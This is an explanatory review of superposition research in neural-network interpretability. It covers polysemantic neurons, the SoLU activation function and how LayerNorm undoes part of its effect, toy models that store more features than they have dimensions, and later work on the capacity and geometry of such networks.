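# Superposition research, 2022–2023: SoLU, Toy Models of Superposition and their follow-ups

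## Why do neurons respond to unrelated things, and did a new activation function help?

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. A persistent obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers turned to superposition to explain why. Between June 2022 and mid-2023, Anthropic's interpretability team tested the idea, first by redesigning part of a language model and then by training networks small enough to understand completely.

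### Neurons, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. One can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. As a working definition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called a feature any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

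In a layer where the architecture makes the coordinate axes special, each coordinate is called a neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, meaning combinations of neurons. When a feature's direction lies along a single axis, one neuron represents that feature. Olah and colleagues found many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including detectors for curves at particular angles.

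They also found neurons like 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so a hidden resemblance does not explain its responses. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which an analyst cannot consider individually.

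The problem is worse in language models. Their usual architecture, the transformer, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another, and MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Both read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) took apart small transformers that had only attention layers. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of such a model is matrix multiplication, so it can be expanded into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output tokens. One path holds word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" following "Barack". In a one-layer model, each of the other paths raises or lowers the chance that token C follows B when A appeared earlier. Both ends of every path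 are tokens, so the analyst never has to work out what the numbers in between represent.

The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this expansion, and MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpreting a network to reading a compiled program. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y are, and a network's variables are its activations.

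### When a coordinate deserves attention

Whether it makes sense to inspect single coordinates of a vector depends on which operations the network applies to it. If the vector passes only through matrix multiplications, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix M, such as a rotation, and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of M. The coordinates change but the output stays exactly the same, so the individual axes have no special meaning. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry, because rotating the vector before the function changes the result. The axes then form a privileged basis, and features may align with them but don't have to.

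By this argument, MLP layers have a privileged basis and the residual stream has none, but trained models depart from the theory. Tim Dettmers had observed that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) followed this up in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails. Features in random directions should give coordinates with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and they dropped to almost exactly 3 when the team rotated the activations at random.

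The team ruled out LayerNorm, a rescaling step inside the transformer, because the outliers stayed after its dependence on the axes was removed. It also found strong evidence against rounding errors in computer arithmetic. The team provisionally blamed the remaining candidate, Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports the same split among nine optimizers on a different task. The rotation argument is therefore right about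 the architecture, but it leaves out the training process.

### The superposition hypothesis before 2022

MLP layers have a privileged basis by design, and yet many of their neurons are polysemantic. An early clue to the reason came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

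v(tie) ≈ α₁·v(clothing) + α₂·v(drawn match) + α₃·v(physical act)

In their model of text, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense. They checked this by fusing pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and training new embeddings. With GloVe, a common embedding method, the new vectors had a cosine similarity to the predicted mixture of 0.91 for up to 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000 (1 would mean the same direction). To separate the senses of real words, they used sparse coding, which searches for a set of directions such that every word vector is a sum of just a few of them. About 2,000 directions were enough, each tied to a topic such as clothing.

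Olah and colleagues saw something similar inside InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it could not have mixed them because it was unable to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover which one is present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

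The hypothesis depends on three claims. First, there are many more useful features than a layer has neurons. Second, each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, as base64 is absent from most text. Third, a space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

Storing features in almost perpendicular directions causes errors called interference. Suppose features i and j have directions given by unit vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ, and only feature i is active, with strength a. Reading off feature j with a dot product then gives a·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) instead of zero, so feature i's activity looks like slight activity of feature j. If features are seldom active together and a nonlinear function can filter out small values, the benefit of storing more features may outweigh the error.

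Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If a layer of two neurons represents two features and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although there are no more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. In mid-2022 most interpretability researchers treated superposition as the default explanation because it was intuitively appealing, although they had little evidence for it.

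### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, set out to train models with less superposition in the first place, on the intuition that this would be easier than untangling it afterwards. They changed one component. Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron on its own. The team replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

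SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Because the fractions must add up to 1, a large value on one neuron shrinks the others. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, but a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons.

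SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team then added an extra LayerNorm after the activation function, hoping to fix problems of scale and make training easier. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Adding it recovered the lost performance, and SoLU models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) now performed like standard models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. On downstream tasks they did better at arithmetic and worse on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, with no general trend.

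A rigorous study of one neuron can take months, and earlier work on a handful of curve detectors had filled two papers, so Elhage and colleagues relied on first impressions to test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. Three raters, all co-authors, spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at typically 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline, in random order and without knowing which was which. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660.

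| Model | Baseline neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap in the smaller models is too large and too consistent to be a sampling accident, but at 64 layers it is about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues could not explain the drop, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which a rater cannot identify in two minutes, or that something about deep models weakens SoLU's effect. The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between baseline and SoLU, so the new activation function accounts for only part of the improvement.

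The clearer neurons let the team see things it had missed, especially in the first MLP layer, where it had made almost no progress despite long effort. One early neuron fires on the word "die" in German text, another on "die" in Dutch and a third on "die" in Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers fires on numbers only when they count people. The best-supported case comes from a one-layer model, where researchers can read directly from a neuron's output weights which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron in that model fires on base64 text. It raises the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words, as we would expect if the neuron represents base64.

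An outside comparison supports the view that SoLU changed more than how individual neurons appear. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes joining part of one model to part of another through a linear map. Feeding SoLU layers into GeLU layers reduced performance more than the reverse. Evaluation on downstream tasks does not readily reveal this difference.

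### How LayerNorm let the suppressed features back in

The added LayerNorm repaired the models' performance, but it also undid part of what SoLU was for. LayerNorm ignores overall scale: if every activation shrinks by the same factor, the standard deviation shrinks by that factor too, and the division cancels it. The denominator of the softmax is just such a common factor, since it is the same sum for every neuron. It therefore drops out:

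LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x·exp(x))

For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). Ignoring its learned adjustments, LayerNorm then turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). The weaker pattern looks suppressed in the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters saw, but the next layer receives both patterns at the same strength.

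The remaining competition between neurons comes from the exponential. Multiplying by exp(x) makes the output of a neuron at 6 about 890 times that of a neuron at 1, so a strong feature on a single neuron still overwhelms everything else. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models hold two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others are spread across many neurons as small activations and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

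One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He took about a thousand text examples from before and after LayerNorm, at many levels of activation, and sorted them by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after. But the result agrees with the algebra and with the team's impression from looking at a variety of other neurons.

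Elhage and colleagues saw this sequence as the first real evidence for superposition, though they called it circumstantial. If networks gain by storing extra features in overlapping directions, performance should fall when overlap is discouraged and recover when it is allowed again, and both happened. But the team had added LayerNorm to improve optimization, and no experiment separated that benefit from the return of hidden features. The paper attributes only "at least part" of the recovery to superposition. Nor could anyone count the features in a language model to confirm that they outnumbered its neurons. Settling the matter required networks whose true features the researchers knew in advance, and the same team built such networks for *Toy Models of Superposition* three months later.

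*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from this episode that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact. It gives this as a reason for people designing interpretable models to constrain the whole network, for example by training with sparse weights.

Anthropic's team later lost confidence in the rating test as well. They added a caveat to the paper that the strongest activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that such neurons would also be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models optimized to have clean strong activations. This doubt applies to SoLU, which favors one dominant feature per neuron and pushes the rest into small activations, where the raters were not looking. The original results already contained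 a sign of the problem, since the rater least willing to ignore small activations passed only about 20% of baseline neurons, compared with about 40% for the other two.

Later work on other models found that a neuron's weaker activations can come from different concepts than its strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responds most strongly to snow-related images and more weakly to dogs. Someone who looked only at the top examples would call it a snow neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that the concepts sharing a polysemantic neuron tend to occupy different bands of activation strength. Editing only the relevant band reduced unintended effects on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching off the whole neuron. By October 2023, Anthropic's team had changed both its method and how it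 evaluated features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained model and examined them over the full range of activations.

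## When does a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Elhage and colleagues knew the true features of their toy networks because they generated the inputs themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstructs them:

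h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. The bias b is a list of learned constants, one per feature. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

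Importance reflects the fact that some features matter more to a task than others, as floppy ears do to a classifier of dog breeds.

After training, the lengths of the vectors Wᵢ show which features the network stores. A length near 1 means the network stores feature i, and a length near 0 means it has dropped it. If the network stores more than m features, it is using superposition.

The first experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in antipodal pairs (two features in opposite directions). At high sparsity, even the most important features shared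 dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

### Why the ReLU matters

For a linear network with normally distributed inputs, Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier work by Saxe and colleagues to get a loss of roughly this form:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Toy Models of Superposition splits a linear network's loss into two terms. The first falls as the network stores more features. The second measures interference, which grows whenever two feature directions overlap, whether they point towards or away from each other. In a linear network, the added interference always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature, so the best solution for a network with m dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

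A model with two features and one hidden dimension shows what the ReLU changes. With W = [1, −1], the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. A linear network outputs x₁ − x₂ for the first feature and x₂ − x₁ for the second. If only the first feature is active, the second output should be zero but is −x₁. Making the features sparser doesn't help, because this error occurs every time either feature is active. A ReLU turns the −x₁ into zero, which is correct.

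The same holds for larger networks. One can split the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, almost all inputs have one active feature or none. Empty inputs only penalize positive biases. If feature i is the only active one and has the value 1, its contribution to the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With zero bias, any feature j whose direction has a negative dot product with Wᵢ adds nothing to the sum, so negative interference does no harm. Positive interference does add to it, but a slightly negative bias can cancel small amounts. However, the bias also lowers the output when feature j is active.

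### Two features competing for one dimension

To find out when sharing a dimension helps, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density (the probability that a feature is active) from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they called a phase diagram, has three regions, in which the network drops the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features as an antipodal pair.

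A short calculation reproduces the main boundary. Let p be the density, I the importance of the second feature (at most 1), and the bias zero. The average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so dropping the second feature costs

Ip/3

The antipodal pair makes no error when only one feature is active. When both are active, which happens with probability p², the ReLU outputs the difference for the larger feature and zero for the smaller. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The pair therefore costs

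p²(1 + I)/6

Sharing a dimension between two features gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature when p < 2I/(1 + I), where p is the feature density and I is the second feature's importance relative to the first. If I is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.18. At a density of 0.05, the loss is 0.0017 from dropping the feature and 0.0005 from sharing. At a density of 0.5, it is 0.017 from dropping and 0.046 from sharing. Sparsity favours superposition because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

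This example fixes the weights at 1 and −1 and has no bias, but a trained network can adjust both. If it drops the second feature, it can set that output to the feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero. The loss from dropping the feature then falls to I(p/3 − p²/4), and the threshold moves from 0.18 to 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison between fixed solutions and found that it agreed well with the trained networks. Where the losses of two solutions cross, the best weights jump from one solution to the other. They called this jump a phase change, using the term for any discontinuous change. The stricter sense in physics requires a discontinuity that appears as a system becomes infinitely large. Networks with three features and two dimensions showed similar boundaries.

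In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, for any weights but still without a bias. He found a fourth outcome that comparing hand-picked solutions had missed. In this "confused feature" phase, both weights are close to 1/√2 and the network outputs a blend of the two features. It appears when both features are dense and important. The formulas above show why. If both features have importance 1 and are always active, the loss is 1/3 for either dropping one feature or storing the two as an antipodal pair, but only 1/12 for outputting their average for both.

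McGrath also found that some boundaries are less sharp than the fixed solutions suggest. The best weights can move smoothly between dropping a feature and sharing as sparsity changes, which explains a blurred area in the trained networks' phase diagram. The change from an antipodal pair to a blend, however, appears to be a jump. Some settings have two separate minima, and training may more easily reach the worse one. The trained phase diagrams therefore show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best possible, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

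### Capacity as a budget

With many features, each one competes with all the others for space. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated this as a budgeting problem. They defined the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if it has a dimension of its own, ½ if it belongs to an antipodal pair of equal-length vectors, and 0 if the network doesn't represent it. Capacity is the same quantity as Elhage and colleagues' feature dimensionality. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

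The best division of capacity depends on how much the loss would fall if each feature had slightly more. If two features share space and extra capacity would reduce the loss more for one of them, moving some to that feature lowers the total loss. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with partial capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal reduction is still above that common level at a capacity of 1, and nothing if it is below that level even at 0. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because with increasing returns the best solution gives every feature either a full dimension or none.

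Scherlis and colleagues answered this question exactly for a different network, which squares its hidden values and adds them up to approximate a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ². Whether features share dimensions in this network depends on their kurtosis k, which rises as they become sparser. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, features never share dimensions. Above 3, a feature has partial capacity, meaning it shares dimensions with others, if its importance vᵢ lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is set by the total capacity budget. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero when active, k = 9/(5p), where p is the density (the probability that a feature is active), so sharing begins below a density of 0.6. The range of importances at which features share is 0.77λ to λ at a density of 0.5, and 0.06λ to λ at a density of 0.05.

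The activation function and the task also affect the outcome. Redwood Research replicated Elhage and colleagues' phase diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues then compared Anthropic's and Redwood's toy networks using squared, ReLU and GeLU activations. All had a sharp boundary at low sparsity and a region of sharing at high sparsity. In Anthropic's networks, however, capacity stayed close to ½ over a large area, presumably because of antipodal pairs, while in Redwood's it rose steadily from 0 to 1. The precise boundaries are therefore specific to particular toy models, and one can't apply them to a language model.

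### From a few features to thousands

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied Anthropic's toy model at a much larger scale, mostly with 10,000 equally important features. They first extended the two-feature argument to networks of any width. Suppose a network stores m features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. Adding one more feature, opposite to one already stored, lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p and raises it by an amount proportional to p². If features are independent and sparse enough, the best solution therefore always uses superposition.

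They then trained networks of increasing width on inputs with an average of 50 active features. Narrow networks stored some features as directions of substantial length and left the rest with lengths near zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. The share of features stored grew smoothly with width until, at a critical width, the network stored all of them.

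Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while interference among stored features falls as the network gets wider. The two costs become comparable at a width of order

Ē·log(n/Ē)

where Ē is the average number of active features and n is the total number. With 50 active features out of 10,000 this gives about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width the loss depends only weakly on width, and well above it the loss falls in proportion to 1/m. If some features are more frequent than others, the network stores the rarest last, and full representation requires a greater width. The formula relies on approximating interference as normally distributed noise, and Guo and colleagues have not tested it on other architectures.

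The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. Elhage and colleagues had used a result from that field to derive an upper bound on how much superposition their model could have. If each feature has a fixed density, adding features makes more of them active at once, which increases interference. The number of features a network can store and recover then grows in proportion to its width rather than exponentially, and the proportion is larger for sparser features.

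### Adding neurons

In the networks described so far, the hidden layer has no privileged basis, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single hidden coordinate is monosemantic. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The experiment used ten features and five neurons. Such small networks were hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each density and kept the one with the lowest loss.

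| Density | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | – |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | each feature in a pair of neurons |

The same architecture produced monosemantic neurons, polysemantic neurons or a mixture, depending only on how sparse the features were. Real networks also often have both kinds of neuron in the same layer.

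However, the experiment is flawed because the task is to copy the input, and a hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. It only restricts how the network can store information, and training counteracts this restriction. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. Without a bias, a network with enough features imitates a bias by averaging over many of them.

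Elhage and colleagues therefore chose a task that requires the ReLU, computing absolute values. Active features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious way to compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this. The team then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by the obvious method. At feature densities of 0.3 and above, every neuron served a single feature. At 0.1 a few became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.001 all of them were highly polysemantic, so the networks were computing with shared neurons as well as storing features in shared dimensions.

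At intermediate densities, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. These neurons' strongest activations come almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations come from a mix of features. This is the pattern that cast doubt on the SoLU ratings.

In one network, two features shared a neuron unevenly, with, for example, input weights [2, −½] and output weights [½, 2]. Input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1] would have made each feature disturb the other equally. With the uneven weights, if the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's value is 2, which contributes the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only a false ¼ to the first. Almost all the interference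 therefore falls on the second feature. Another neuron, active when the first feature is positive, removes this interference by pushing the second output below zero, where the final ReLU sets it to zero. However, the network may then miss the second feature when both are active.

### Computing takes more width than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024) later showed, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, that a network cannot compute as many features as it can store. They considered networks that compute N outputs at once, such as the logical AND of N chosen pairs of inputs, with only a few inputs active at a time. Such a network needs at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons, whereas about log N neurons can be enough to store N sparse features.

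The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a network's weights must be able to encode any reordering of N inputs. There are N! reorderings, so specifying one takes about N·log N bits. A fixed number of layers with n neurons each has on the order of n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least of order N·log N. For a million outputs, this means roughly 4,500 neurons, compared with about 20 for storage, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound, using on the order of √N·log N neurons. Computing in superposition can still save many neurons, but the saving is no longer exponential.

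The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task of a given kind, and a network built for one fixed task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives the readout for that pair. Some randomly initialized networks also allow this kind of readout, so finding a computed feature in a layer doesn't prove that the network uses it.

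It is harder to establish whether ordinary training produces such solutions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes the ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

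Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network encoded its inputs in random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a connection carried them past the neurons straight to the output. This was equivalent to changing the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. When they removed M, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M.

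Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss instead. (Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the group is partly correcting its own result.) With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they tested without superposition. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested.

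The absolute-value networks shared neurons under ordinary squared error. One possible reason for the difference is their final ReLU, which discards negative interference. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so interference of either sign adds to the error.

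## What shapes do stored features form, and what changes when data are scarce?

A network that shares dimensions among its features can arrange their directions in many ways. To compare arrangements, Elhage and colleagues used feature dimensionality, which equals the capacity defined by Scherlis and colleagues and can be written as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the vector Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together point along the direction of Wᵢ.

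If each feature vector has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature's dot product with its partner is −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, the dot product with each of the other two features is −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, the dot products are about 0.31 with each of the two nearest features and −0.81 with each of the other two. Their squares add up to 1.5, so D = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In each case, D equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them.

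### Features as corners of polytopes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 features in 30 dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only their sparsity varied between networks. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then, over a wide range, near 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features.

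The dimensionalities of individual features also clustered at a few other fractions. Each fraction corresponded to a polytope, a generalization of polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Feature dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

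Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. Minimizing the toy model's loss is a similar problem when features are very sparse. If the stored vectors all have length 1 and the biases are zero, the loss is lowest when the vectors are spread over a sphere so that positive dot products, the only ones that cause errors, are as small as possible.

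Some solutions to the Thomson problem appeared only as separate parts. Five electrons on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3, matching the triangle, and 1/2, matching the pair, rather than the 3/5 that each would have if five features shared three dimensions equally. Features in one part do not interfere with features in the other, which may lower the loss by limiting how many features can interfere at once.

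In 2022, Scherlis and colleagues showed that features split into mutually perpendicular blocks whenever their dimensionalities add up to m, the number of hidden dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues developed this into a fuller account of the toy model in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and the feature dimensionalities added up to close to m in all of them.

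The proof compares each feature's dimensionality with its leverage score, a standard measure of how much one vector in a set contributes to the set's span. The dimensionality can never exceed the leverage score, and the leverage scores add up to m. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, the two must be equal for every feature. They can be equal only if each feature lies within a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, a subspace in which the matrix stretches every vector by the same factor. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that do not interfere with each other.

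Within a group, the features form a tight frame, which means they jointly cover every direction of their subspace equally. A feature's dimensionality is then ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ. For p features of equal length in d dimensions, this equals d/p, which gives the fractions in the table.

The theorem does not explain why the groups are small. A single tight frame of 400 equally long vectors in 30 dimensions would also use all the capacity, giving each feature a dimensionality of 0.075. In Scherlis and colleagues' network with squared activations, the best solution is always one large, less orderly block. Being a tight frame determines a group's shape only when the group has one more feature than dimensions, as in a triangle or tetrahedron. At high sparsity, a few features in Ivanov and colleagues' networks spread over several eigenspaces, and the team has confirmed only in toy models that the total reaches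 m.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true". They thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model, and they were much less sure that real networks would show it than that they would show superposition. They had no reason to suspect a programming error, since Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clustering independently. But the shapes may depend on scale. Guo and colleagues associate polytopes with networks that have few dimensions and few active features. They predicted the number of stored features and the loss well in their networks with 10,000 features by treating the overlaps as random, without reference to polytopes.

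### Unequal and correlated features

In real data, features differ in frequency and often occur together. Elhage and colleagues first changed the frequency of one feature in a network that stored five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. The other four features moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to one that dropped the rare feature and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs.

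The team then created correlated features by making all the features in a set active or inactive together. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the networks stored the members of each pair at right angles, so they did not interfere despite always being active together. Features from different pairs did overlap, but they were active together only by chance. The team also created anticorrelated features by allowing only one feature in a set to be active at a time. The networks stored these in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension causes no error.

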